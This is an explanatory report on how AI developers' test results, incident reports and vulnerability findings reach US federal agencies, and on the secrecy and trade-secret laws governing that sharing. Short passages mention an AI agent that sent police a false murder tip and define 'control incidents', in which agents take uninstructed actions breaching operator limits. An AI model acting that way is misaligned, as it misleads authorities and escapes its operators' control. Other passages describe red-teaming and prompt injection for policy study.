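# How AI developers' sensitive findings reach and move between US federal agencies

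## What AI developers tell the government, and which agencies could use it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, give the US government information that they do not give the public. They let government testers try a model before its release, share results from their own tests, and warn officials about how a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a network. Most of this is voluntary. The information usually goes first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. But many of the people who could tell how serious a finding is work elsewhere, such as in the nuclear weapons laboratories or the intelligence agencies. Whether a finding reaches them depends on presidential orders, agreements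 with companies and secrecy rules, some of which the government has not published.

The office has had three names. Under President Biden it was the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a 2024 notice that the agency has since updated. By October 2026 it had become the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST's page for the office. The last change followed a 29 September 2026 order in which President Trump told executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super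 Intelligence’*. CAISI is still the most convenient name for the office because it had that name when it signed its 2026 agreements.

### What a developer hands over

The most revealing thing a developer can give the government is the model itself. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply models for testing with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If a tester asks an ordinary model how to make a nerve agent, it will probably refuse, and the tester won't find out whether the model could give the answer. The government wants to know this because people regularly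 get around safeguards. The version given to testers can therefore be more dangerous than the one the public will use.

Developers also give the government the results of their own tests. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. A company might report, for instance, that its model helped a volunteer without laboratory training past a difficult step in growing a virus. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the largest models to send the government their red-team results, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. These results save the government from repeating expensive work, but the company chose the test and knows far better than the government what it left out.

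A third kind of material concerns other people's products. Models that write code well are also good at finding mistakes in it, so a developer's model may find, for example, a flaw in a common web browser that lets a malicious page take over the computer. A description of the flaw would show attackers how to exploit it until the browser's maker issues a fix and users install it, after which the description is mostly harmless. An executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, provides for a clearinghouse to confirm such flaws and coordinate their repair. In *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the German technology outlet heise pointed out that the order does not mandate public disclosure, and objected that the National Security Agency (NSA) and others would in effect decide if and when a flaw gets fixed.

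Developers also report when something has gone wrong. Some reports concern misuse, such as when a developer catches a customer using a model to write malicious software. Others concern a model that misbehaves without anyone telling it to. Worry about this second kind has grown as companies build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with access to tools and networks. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

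In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition of a "control incident" in their voluntary guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It is an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an outsider has hidden instructions in the text the agent reads (prompt injection), the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, and so do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The harm may be identical, but uninstructed actions point to a fault in the agent while prompt injection points to an attacker, and different agencies will want to know about each. The guidance also covers near-misses, in which an incident was a real possibility but did not happen.

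### The agencies and what they would want

CAISI is the developers' main point of contact in the government. It leads unclassified evaluations of what commercial models can do, and focuses on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It is small for the job, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. It can test models on almost any subject, but for several subjects it needs someone else to interpret the results.

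Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Only people who know how the weapons work can judge whether a model's description of one is correct, and most of them work for the Energy Department or its contractors. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the US nuclear stockpile and oversees the laboratories that design the weapons. The department's other national laboratories have chemists, biologists and large computers. Ten laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, joined the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group of testers that AISI set up in November 2024 (PNNL, 2024).

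The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, is the natural reader for findings about biology. An NIH virologist could judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work or only sounds plausible. NIH is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, which would also have to respond to the outbreak if someone followed advice that worked.

More agencies could use cyber findings. The NSA collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, two jobs that NSA (2026) groups together as cryptology. It works with companies on AI through its AI Security Center, which was renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center in autumn 2026. In August 2026, the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA's two jobs can conflict when someone finds a new flaw, because those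 defending networks want it fixed quickly, while those breaking into foreign networks may want to use it.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has no such divided interest. It helps protect civilian federal networks and the companies that run power, water and other essential services. An official told MeriTalk that CISA compares incident reports to spot attack campaigns and warn the likely next victims (*CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). The Treasury is the federal agency responsible for the financial sector's security, so it would want early warning of a model that can break into payment systems.

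The Defense Department (called the Department of War in the 2026 orders) needs findings partly because it is putting AI models into its own operations and has to know whether they are reliable there, as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes and oversees that use. If a tester finds that a hidden line of text can make a model ignore its instructions, the CDAO would want to know before the model goes into a planning tool.

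The intelligence community, which includes the CIA and the NSA, can report whether a foreign government or terrorist group is attempting the task in question and which step is holding it up. No test of a model will show this. A model that explains that step matters more than one that explains every other step.

The White House offices at the top run no tests, but they need to know enough to decide whether, for example, to ask a company to hold back a release. The National Security Council staff coordinates the departments on security matters and prepares decisions for the president, and the National Cyber Director advises him on cyber policy. CAISI may now report directly to one of these offices or to another close to them. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that people at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics there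 worried that the centre's findings could be altered or muted, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals with AI in national security work, is addressed to some of these bodies but not others. Its fifteen addressees include the secretaries of the Treasury, War, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence chiefs, the national security adviser and the National Cyber Director. They do not include the secretary of health or the secretary of commerce, whose department houses CAISI. The list doesn't settle who receives test results, but the omission of commerce is a little odd because developers are supposed to go to CAISI first.

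### How a finding gets from one agency to another

An agency can forward a report to another reader, who then gets what the agency wrote down or received, along with any limits that came with it. People in cybersecurity often mark such limits with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a voluntary labelling scheme. The October 2026 guidance is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may pass it on. TLP:RED, the most restrictive label, limits a message to its individual recipients.

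Sometimes a company reports the same incident to several agencies itself, rather than relying on one agency to forward it to the others. Under the October guidance, it would first make the reports the law requires, including those to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA's centre about the AI side of the incident, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The legal requirements are not yet settled. A rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours was awaiting White House approval on 11 November 2026, MeriTalk reported.

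People from a second agency can also join the test. NIST said in May 2026 that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which by then had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not say which agencies had joined which tests. The agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings, where a specialist can compare a model's answers with classified information.

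Findings can also reach officials through briefings, given in a meeting or a short paper. Most senior officials who hear of a finding will hear of it this way. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that briefings to policymakers are infrequent because too few experts are available to give them, and that those that happen are "high-level and sanitized". It says one question that goes unanswered is whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

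These differences determine how much the second agency can do with what it learns. Someone who takes part in the testing sees the model's full answers, including the failed attempts, and can ask follow-up questions, while an official in a briefing gets someone else's conclusion. Suppose a model gives instructions for making a toxic chemical but gets one step wrong. The summary might fairly say that the instructions did not work, but a chemist who read the whole exchange might notice that any competent student would correct the mistake, and be much more worried.

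The same problem arises with agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only the end result, such as whether a flight had been booked correctly, and that an agent can pass such a check after making a huge mistake on the way. He was criticising the design of tests, but a briefing that reports only the final score also leaves out such mistakes, however good the test was.

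### More readers, more risk

Raw results are dangerous to share widely, even though the points above seem to favor showing them to as many specialists as possible. The transcript of a successful weapons test may contain much of what an attacker would want, and details of an unrepaired software flaw are worth stealing. The material may also include trade secrets or details of a product that competitors have not seen. Every additional reader might leak it, get hacked, or forward it to a colleague who seems to need it.

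Where sharing is voluntary, companies can hold back information for their own reasons. An inspector general's report on the sharing of cyberattack data found that companies had shared less because they worried about competition, legal exposure, lost business and the regulatory consequences of cooperating with law enforcement, according to the law firm Wiley in *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*. Some agencies also preferred to keep what they had received inside the federal government, or to share it only with the industry they were responsible for. The report was not about AI models, but companies would probably be at least as cautious about sharing information on a model they have not yet released.

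The government usually shares classified material on a need-to-know basis. In addition to a reader having a security clearance, someone must decide that the reader requires the information for an authorised task. This limits the number of readers, but whoever decides has to guess in advance who would understand the finding, and may well guess wrong when the result is of a new kind. An agency can add readers later but cannot take back a finding that has leaked, so it is tempting to start with a short list and leave it short.

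## The rules on who inside government may see a company's information

Need-to-know and several other federal rules on sensitive information long predate the government's AI institute. Which rules apply depends on the information. Officials can classify it, and if they don't, they may still have to protect it as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Separate laws cover company secrets and information about nuclear weapons. A single report from an AI developer could fall under all of these rules at once.

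Most of the rules exist to keep information from the public and leave agencies fairly free to share it with each other. There are exceptions, including a very strict one for nuclear information. But very few of the rules require anyone to pass information on, so an official who would rather keep a finding inside the agency usually doesn't need a legal excuse.

### Classified information

Presidents have mostly set the rules on classified information by executive order, as Franklin Roosevelt did in 1940. The Supreme Court has said that the president's authority over this information comes mainly from the Constitution, not from Congress. Whether that gives him complete control is open to dispute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). In a 1994 law, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Access to Classified Information*, Congress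 required the president to establish procedures for access.

The main rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed. Federal regulations still named it, in their edition of 8 June 2026, as the order that defines classified information. Under it, an official may classify something only if four conditions hold:

- The official has written authority to classify.
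- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it (or had someone produce it).
- The information falls into one of eight categories.
- The official expects that a leak would damage national security, and can describe the damage.

The order's categories include weapons of mass destruction, the weaknesses of important systems, and scientific or technological matters that bear on national security. Many findings about AI models would fit at least one, so the condition about ownership matters more for developers. Officials can classify the result if a government tester gets a model to explain a nerve agent, but if the company's own staff got the same answer a week earlier, the order gives officials no obvious way to classify the company's record of it.

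Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that the separate facts do not. This provision is much older than today's language models but fits them rather well, because a model's output could do harm by selecting the right facts and putting them in order, even if every fact is in a textbook.

Few testers have the authority to classify anything. If a federal employee or contractor without that authority produces something that seems to need classifying, they must protect it and promptly send it to an agency that has the authority and an interest in the subject. That agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This is one of the few rules that require someone to pass on a finding. It would, for example, require a CAISI tester to send a worrying result about chemical weapons to an agency that deals with them. It does not cover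 a company that has only volunteered information.

Under section 4.1 of the order, a person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. Eligibility, usually called a security clearance, depends on a background investigation under the companion order, the White House's *Access to Classified Information*.

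The 2009 order defines need-to-know as a decision, made within the executive branch, that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in an authorised government function. A virologist at NIH with a Top Secret clearance, for example, can't see a classified transcript about growing viruses just because it interests her, or even because she would probably notice something the testers had missed. Somebody has to decide that she requires that transcript for a particular job. Because the definition covers assisting, officials could create the need by asking for her opinion. But they would have to think of asking her, and she can't easily suggest it if she doesn't know that the transcript exists.

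An agency that receives a classified document from another agency can often pass it to a third without asking, as long as the new readers meet the three conditions. Documents from before the order took effect still need the consent of the agency that created them, as do newer documents that the originator has marked as needing permission first. Intelligence agencies mark such documents ORCON, short for "originator controlled".

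If the Energy Department classifies a test result and gives it to the NSA, it could add a marking that requires the NSA to ask permission before sending the result to CISA. Energy could then refuse or take a long time to answer. Without the marking, the NSA could send the result to CISA the same day without telling Energy.

The order also counts the whole Defense Department as one agency for this purpose, including the NSA and the department's AI office, the CDAO. The NSA and the CDAO could therefore share a document with each other without CISA's consent, even if CISA had marked it as needing that consent. Readers would still have to meet the need-to-know requirement, and separate directives protect intelligence sources and methods.

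The attorney general, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of four departments (State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security) may set tighter limits by creating special access programs, which restrict information to a small group when the normal rules would not protect it well enough. The secretary of commerce, whose department houses CAISI, cannot do so without the president's authorisation. But if there is an imminent threat to life, or the defence of the homeland requires it, an agency head may show classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify, even if its originator has marked it as needing permission to share. The agency must then promptly tell the originator.

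The White House order generally favors sharing classified information among people who qualify. Agencies must make it as accessible to them as possible and update their regular distribution lists at least once a year.

### Controlled unclassified information

CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, so the classification rules will not cover much of what it handles. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) sets a common system for handling unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Agencies previously used their own labels and procedures, which made sharing harder. The regulation was in force in the edition of 8 June 2026.

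An agency can protect unclassified information only if a law, regulation or policy specifically requires or permits it to do so. The general authority of an agency head does not count. A company's trade secrets qualify easily, because the Freedom of Information Act specifically exempts them from release. It is less clear which law, regulation or policy would cover a government tester's own note that a model gives good advice on making a toxin, if the note is unclassified and contains no company secrets.

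The Government Contractor (2024), a journal for companies that sell to the government, described confusion among defence contractors about which information counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI), and blamed the existing guidance for adding to it. AI testers would have the additional problem that much of their material is new.

The test for access to CUI is much looser than need-to-know. Agencies should give people access if doing so furthers a "lawful Government purpose" and no law or authorised marking forbids it. The regulation defines such a purpose as any activity, mission or function that the government authorises or recognises as within its legal powers, or within those of bodies such as state and local police. If the virologist's transcript were CUI, she would need no clearance, only a purpose such as studying biological risks for NIH. The sender would have to reasonably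 expect that she had such a purpose, but nobody would have to decide that she required the transcript.

Agencies can narrow the distribution with markings from an approved list. These are the ones most likely to matter for an AI finding:

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| FED ONLY | Federal employees and members of the armed forces |
| FEDCON | The same people, and contractors who need it for their contract work |
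| DL ONLY | Only the people or organisations on an attached list |
| NOFORN | No foreign governments, foreign nationals or international organisations |

A tester who wants only government specialists to read a chemistry result might mark it FED ONLY, perhaps without realising that this would shut out many of the people best able to understand it. Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons, so most of the scientists there are not federal employees. FEDCON would let them read the result. Similarly, NOFORN would keep a result from CAISI's British counterpart, which tests many of the same companies' models.

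Only the agency that designated the information as CUI may add these markings. If CAISI designates a report and sends it to the NSA, the NSA must ask CAISI before restricting it further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies should use the markings sparingly, and an official who still has serious doubts about a marking after checking the agency's policy should leave it off.

The rules do not cover information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not get from the government or create for it. A developer could therefore publish its own test results even though officials who hold a copy have to protect them.

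### Company secrets

The Trade Secrets Act is probably the law that would most worry an official holding a developer's report. It bars federal employees from disclosing trade secrets and other confidential business information unless a law authorises them to. An employee who breaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal. Congress last amended it in 2008, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. Prosecutions are rare, and TRAC, which tracks federal court cases, lists two in fiscal year 2026.

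The act covers anyone who "discloses, or makes known in any manner" a company's secrets. Read literally, this could include an official at CAISI who shares them with a colleague at the NSA. Justice Department lawyers have considered several times whether the act covers sharing within the government, and each time they have allowed the sharing they were reviewing. Agencies generally treat these opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them.

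In 1981, intelligence and law enforcement agencies wanted information that the Commerce Department had collected from exporters, and Commerce argued that the Trade Secrets Act barred it from sharing. The Department of Justice rejected that argument in *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981). The export law also had its own confidentiality clause, part of which barred officials from letting information be "published or disclosed". That wording could have covered disclosure to anyone, but the department's lawyers concluded that it prohibited only disclosure to the public, because the debates in Congress showed that members had worried about competitors learning the names of customers and the prices of goods.

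The Department of Justice's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) is the fullest treatment of these rules. The office that regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big mortgage finance companies, wanted to exchange confidential information about them with other financial regulators. The department's lawyers concluded that this would not violate the Act. They relied on a general presumption that agencies may freely share what they hold, which they traced to the president's control of the executive branch. Under that presumption, Congress must use unmistakable language if it wants to stop agencies from sharing information they need for their official duties.

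They also had some support from the courts. In *Emerson Electric v. Schlesinger* (1979), two agencies fighting job discrimination wanted to exchange company records, and a federal appeals court doubted that Congress had meant the Trade Secrets Act to stop any transfer between agencies. In a case Shell Oil brought the same year, another federal court assumed for the sake of argument that the act did apply to such transfers. It still allowed sharing with agencies that had a legitimate need, because it found that an energy law permitted this.

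The Department of Justice lawyers avoided choosing between these positions by finding that the mortgage regulator's own statute implied permission to share, partly because it let the regulator use other agencies' staff and information. That permission was enough to make the disclosures "authorized by law", whether or not the act applied. The opinion is therefore less useful to CAISI than it first seems. The presumption in favour of sharing is strong, but a careful lawyer would still want to find something that authorises CAISI to share.

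The Paperwork Reduction Act allows an agency to give another agency information it has collected, and allows the White House budget director to order it to, unless this would be inconsistent with other law. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperation of agencies in making information available*, penalties for unlawful disclosure then apply to the receiving agency's staff as well. But a "collection" usually means putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The 1999 lawyers could not use this route because their regulator dealt with only two companies. CAISI would often have the same difficulty, since very few companies build frontier models and each has its own arrangement with the government.

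CAISI's lawyers could look instead to the laws that govern NIST, its parent agency, or to a presidential order, but the company's written consent would be simpler. This is one reason the agreements between developers and the government matter so much, even though the law already favours sharing. Government programmes can also have their own confidentiality terms, as the early-access scheme in EO 14409 does.

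The opinions also contain little about the national laboratories, as their subject is information passed between federal agencies. The Trade Secrets Act names federal employees and a few specific groups of outsiders, but not the contractors who run the laboratories. A developer whose secrets might go to a laboratory would be wise to check that the laboratory's contract, or a separate nondisclosure agreement, gives equivalent protection.

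The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the basis of a later lawsuit over the government's AI testing framework, lets members of the public request federal records. Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and commercial information that is privileged or confidential, according to a post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. A developer's unpublished test results would probably meet this standard if the developer had asked for such a promise.

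The exemption does not affect sharing between agencies, because they do not use FOIA to get records from each other. It covers only information that the government obtained from outside, so CAISI's own conclusions about a model would need a different exemption, except where they reveal what the company supplied.

Congress added further protection for companies that do research with federal laboratories. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* allows an agency to let its laboratories sign such agreements with outside partners. Paragraph (c)(7) forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential business information that the partner supplies, and it lets the government protect results of the joint work for up to five years. A summary published with the U.S. Code's *Title 15, §3710a* also mentions up to 30 years in special cases, such as certain nuclear information.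 Protection for joint results could help a developer, because the results of a joint test might not otherwise count as the company's secrets.

The law does not specify whether "disclosed" includes disclosure to another agency. It probably does not, given how the Department of Justice read the export law in 1981 and because the five-year protection expressly includes exemption from FOIA, which governs disclosure to the public. But the 1981 reading relied partly on what members of Congress had said about exports. A developer that cares about the answer should have it written into the agreement.

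Congress can explicitly restrict sharing between agencies, as it did in the Privacy Act, which bars an agency from disclosing certain records about individuals "to another agency" unless an exception applies. If a developer tells CAISI that a named customer used its model to write malicious software, and CAISI files the report under the customer's name, CAISI may have to find an exception before it can give the name to the police. The name may therefore be harder to share than confidential details of the model. One exception allows disclosure when the head of a law enforcement agency requests a particular record in writing.

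### Nuclear information

Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is classified without an official deciding that it should be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Information on these subjects is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, so lawyers often call it "born secret". It stays Restricted Data until the government removes it from the category. The government has removed a great deal, including most of the basic science and much of what engineers need to run civilian reactors.

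The definition does not depend on who produced the information. Congress first adopted it in 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and hoped to remain so for a while. A bomb design that a private physicist worked out at home would have been as useful to a foreign government as a stolen blueprint. If the law had protected the design only after an official had seen and classified it, the protection might have come too late.

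It is less clear how far the government can enforce this against private people. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had no security clearance and had relied largely on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

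On its face, the definition of Restricted Data would also cover a weapon design that a language model wrote on a company's computers. Developers may want to ask a model detailed questions about nuclear weapons to find out whether it is dangerous. If it answers well, they could end up holding Restricted Data. Probably nobody in the company has both the expertise to recognise such data and permission to see it, so the developers may not be able to tell whether the model's answers are good or bad.

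Restricted Data also has stricter rules for sharing within the government. The White House order of 2009 leaves these rules to the Atomic Energy Act, so a president can't relax them by revising the order. The Energy Department issues its own clearances for nuclear information, known as Q and L, and the Defense Department has separate arrangements under the act. A Top Secret clearance from a department such as Commerce is usually not enough to see Restricted Data. Anyone who sees it must also need that particular information for their work.

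### One report with three parts

To see how the rules combine, suppose a developer has tested an unreleased model with help from a nuclear weapons laboratory and sends CAISI a report. The report contains 200 pages of raw transcripts in which testers asked the model about building a nuclear weapon, along with a laboratory scientist's judgement of which answers were right. The developer has also written a one-page summary for senior officials.

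The transcripts are the hardest to handle, because CAISI can't tell which rules apply until someone qualified has read them. If the model only repeated information from an encyclopaedia, the transcripts are not Restricted Data, but they still reveal how an unreleased product behaves, and the developer will want CAISI to treat them as confidential business information. If the model produced real design information, the Atomic Energy Act applies. Until CAISI knows, its safest course is to assume the Act applies and show the transcripts only to people with nuclear clearances.

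The scientist's judgement may be more sensitive than the transcripts. A model's description of a bomb might mix truth and nonsense, and an untrained reader could not tell them apart. A short note marking step four as correct and step five as wrong would let him do so. That note would very likely be Restricted Data even if every sentence in the transcripts came from a public website.

How widely the summary can be shared depends on what the developer puts in it. If it repeats the scientist's corrections, it needs the same protection as the judgement. The developer could instead write only that the model gave no significant help, or that it gave enough to justify delaying the release. Even then, someone at the Energy Department authorized to review nuclear information should check the summary, because confirming that a model got something right can reveal a secret.

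| Part of the report | Main rules | Who inside government could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, before a nuclear review | Handle as possible Restricted Data | Reviewers with nuclear clearances who need to see them |
| Transcripts, if the review finds no Restricted Data | Trade Secrets Act, FOIA Exemption 4 and CUI rules | Officials with a lawful government purpose, and laboratory contractors if the markings and agreements allow |
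| Transcripts, if the review finds Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | People with nuclear clearances who need the information |
| The scientist's judgement | Atomic Energy Act | People with nuclear clearances who need the information |
| Summary that repeats details of the judgement | Atomic Energy Act | People with nuclear clearances who need the information |
| Summary that a reviewer has cleared as unclassified | CUI rules, if it contains company secrets | Officials with a lawful government purpose, with no clearance |

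The table covers material that no official has classified under the 2009 order. Officials might classify some pages if, for instance, the transcripts also discussed how to get past the guards at a nuclear site. Only people with an ordinary security clearance and a need to know could then read those pages.

The National Cyber Director might therefore read the summary but have no right to see why the scientist reached that conclusion. A laboratory chemist with the right clearance for the judgement might never see the summary, because someone had marked it FED ONLY.

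The people who prepare the report can avoid some of this by separating the judgement from the summary. The White House order takes a similar approach to ordinary classified documents, requiring agencies to mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate annex. If the developer and the laboratory send the judgement separately through a secure channel, CAISI can circulate the summary on the day it arrives. Otherwise, CAISI has to protect the whole file as nuclear information until someone with the right clearance has time to separate the two.

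## 2023 to September 2024: reports to Commerce and nuclear tests with Energy

In 2024 developers began giving the US government information about dangerous capabilities in three new ways. In January the Commerce Department demanded written answers from companies building the largest models. In April staff at the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, began testing one of Anthropic's models in a top secret computer system. In August Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let AISI test their major new models before release. Only the reports to Commerce were compulsory, and President Trump ended that requirement after about a year.

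### The duty to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of *EO 14110*, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations, gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order used this term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a chemical or nuclear weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

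Until Commerce worked out a better test, the order based the duty on how much computing a developer used to train a model. The duty applied above 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

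Commerce had to consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence when it revised the thresholds. These agencies could therefore influence which companies reported, but section 4.2 did not give them a right to read the reports. The section required companies to inform "the Federal Government" and did not name any reader outside Commerce.

Companies had to describe their training plans and say who held each model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run a copy of it. They also had to explain how they protected both from attack. Most importantly for this subject, they owed the government their red-team results, along with an account of what they had done to make the model safer. NIST was supposed to write guidance on this testing. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they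 had run on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model could copy itself or spread

The list left out chemical and nuclear weapons, although the definition of a dual-use model mentioned both. A developer that had never tested its model on viruses also had nothing to report about them.

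### A defence law from 1950

A president can direct the Commerce Department, but the department can compel a private company to act only if a law gives it that power. Biden based his AI testing and reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, thought it notable that he had used a Cold War law for this purpose.

Section 705 of the act lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. In 2003 Congress clarified that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce already did such studies through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is better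 known for controlling exports of sensitive technology. So the developers' reports went to BIS rather than AISI, although both were part of Commerce.

BIS had to explain how a chatbot's knowledge of biology related to the defence industry. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of military equipment were building AI into their products and needed models that were reliable and hard to hack. It also argued that the government had to prepare the industry for enemies who might use these models to develop weapons. The second argument is much closer to the usual reason for wanting red-team results. BIS set out no procedure for sending an alarming result to an agency that could interpret it, such as NIH for a finding about viruses.

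### Confidential from whom?

Under Section 705(d), information collected this way "shall not be published or disclosed" if the president considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. Companies don't need to ask, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats every survey answer as confidential under its own regulations (*15 CFR Part 702*). An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The under secretary who runs BIS can lift the restriction only after deciding that keeping the information secret is contrary to the interest of the national defence.

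Showing a report to another agency probably doesn't count as disclosing it, given how the Justice Department read the same words in the export law in 1981, though this is not obvious. The history of section 705 also supports this reading. From 1953 to 1992, the section had an extra paragraph about information from the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War. That paragraph barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress seems to have thought it needed additional words to stop agencies from sharing information, and section 705(d) has no such words today.

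BIS could therefore probably have shown the reports to the NNSA or the NSA. But an official who risked prison for sharing them unlawfully might reasonably have wanted the under secretary's permission first.

### What BIS collected

BIS sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It later confirmed in its proposed rule that it had collected information this way, but did not name the companies that answered or say whether any other agency had seen the answers. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and computing clusters.

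BIS also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the main computing threshold. The first answers therefore probably contained more plans than test results, since a company can't red-team a model it has not trained.

BIS's usual practice weakly suggests that other agencies might have been involved. It generally carries out industry studies at another agency's request, and the two choose together which companies to question, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2015). The requesting agency presumably gets the finished study, but the rule does not entitle it to the individual answers. But the AI survey began with a presidential order, so there may have been no partner agency. The 2015 rule also lets BIS ask companies for information that another agency has but BIS can't get, which suggests that BIS did not expect agencies to share everything with each other.

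In September 2024 BIS proposed to follow the survey with regular reports. Each quarter, companies would tell the bureau about any very large training runs under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions, including about red-team results, and they would have 30 days to answer. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, but not who else in government should see it.

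This timetable would have been slow for an urgent warning. A company that discovered on 20 April that its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus might not have sent its next notice until 15 July. It could then have taken until mid-August to answer BIS's questions, and by then it might have released the model.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation. The quarterly reports would have needed a new section 702.7 in the regulations on BIS surveys, but *15 CFR Part 702*, Counsel Stack's online copy of those regulations, still ends at section 702.6.

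The revocation ended Biden's instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The president may use that section while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, so a president could demand the same red-team results again without a new law. The answers BIS had already collected presumably remain confidential.

### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

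Section 4.1(b) of Biden's order gave the Energy Department 270 days to develop a plan for tools to test whether a model's output posed nuclear, chemical, biological or other threats. The order also told the department to develop guardrails against these threats and to consult private AI companies. But this section did not let the department demand a model, so it needed a company willing to provide one.

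With Anthropic's consent, NNSA staff started red-teaming the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They wanted to know whether someone could misuse the models for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. They later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. Anthropic announced the work in November 2024. Axios did not report which side first suggested it.

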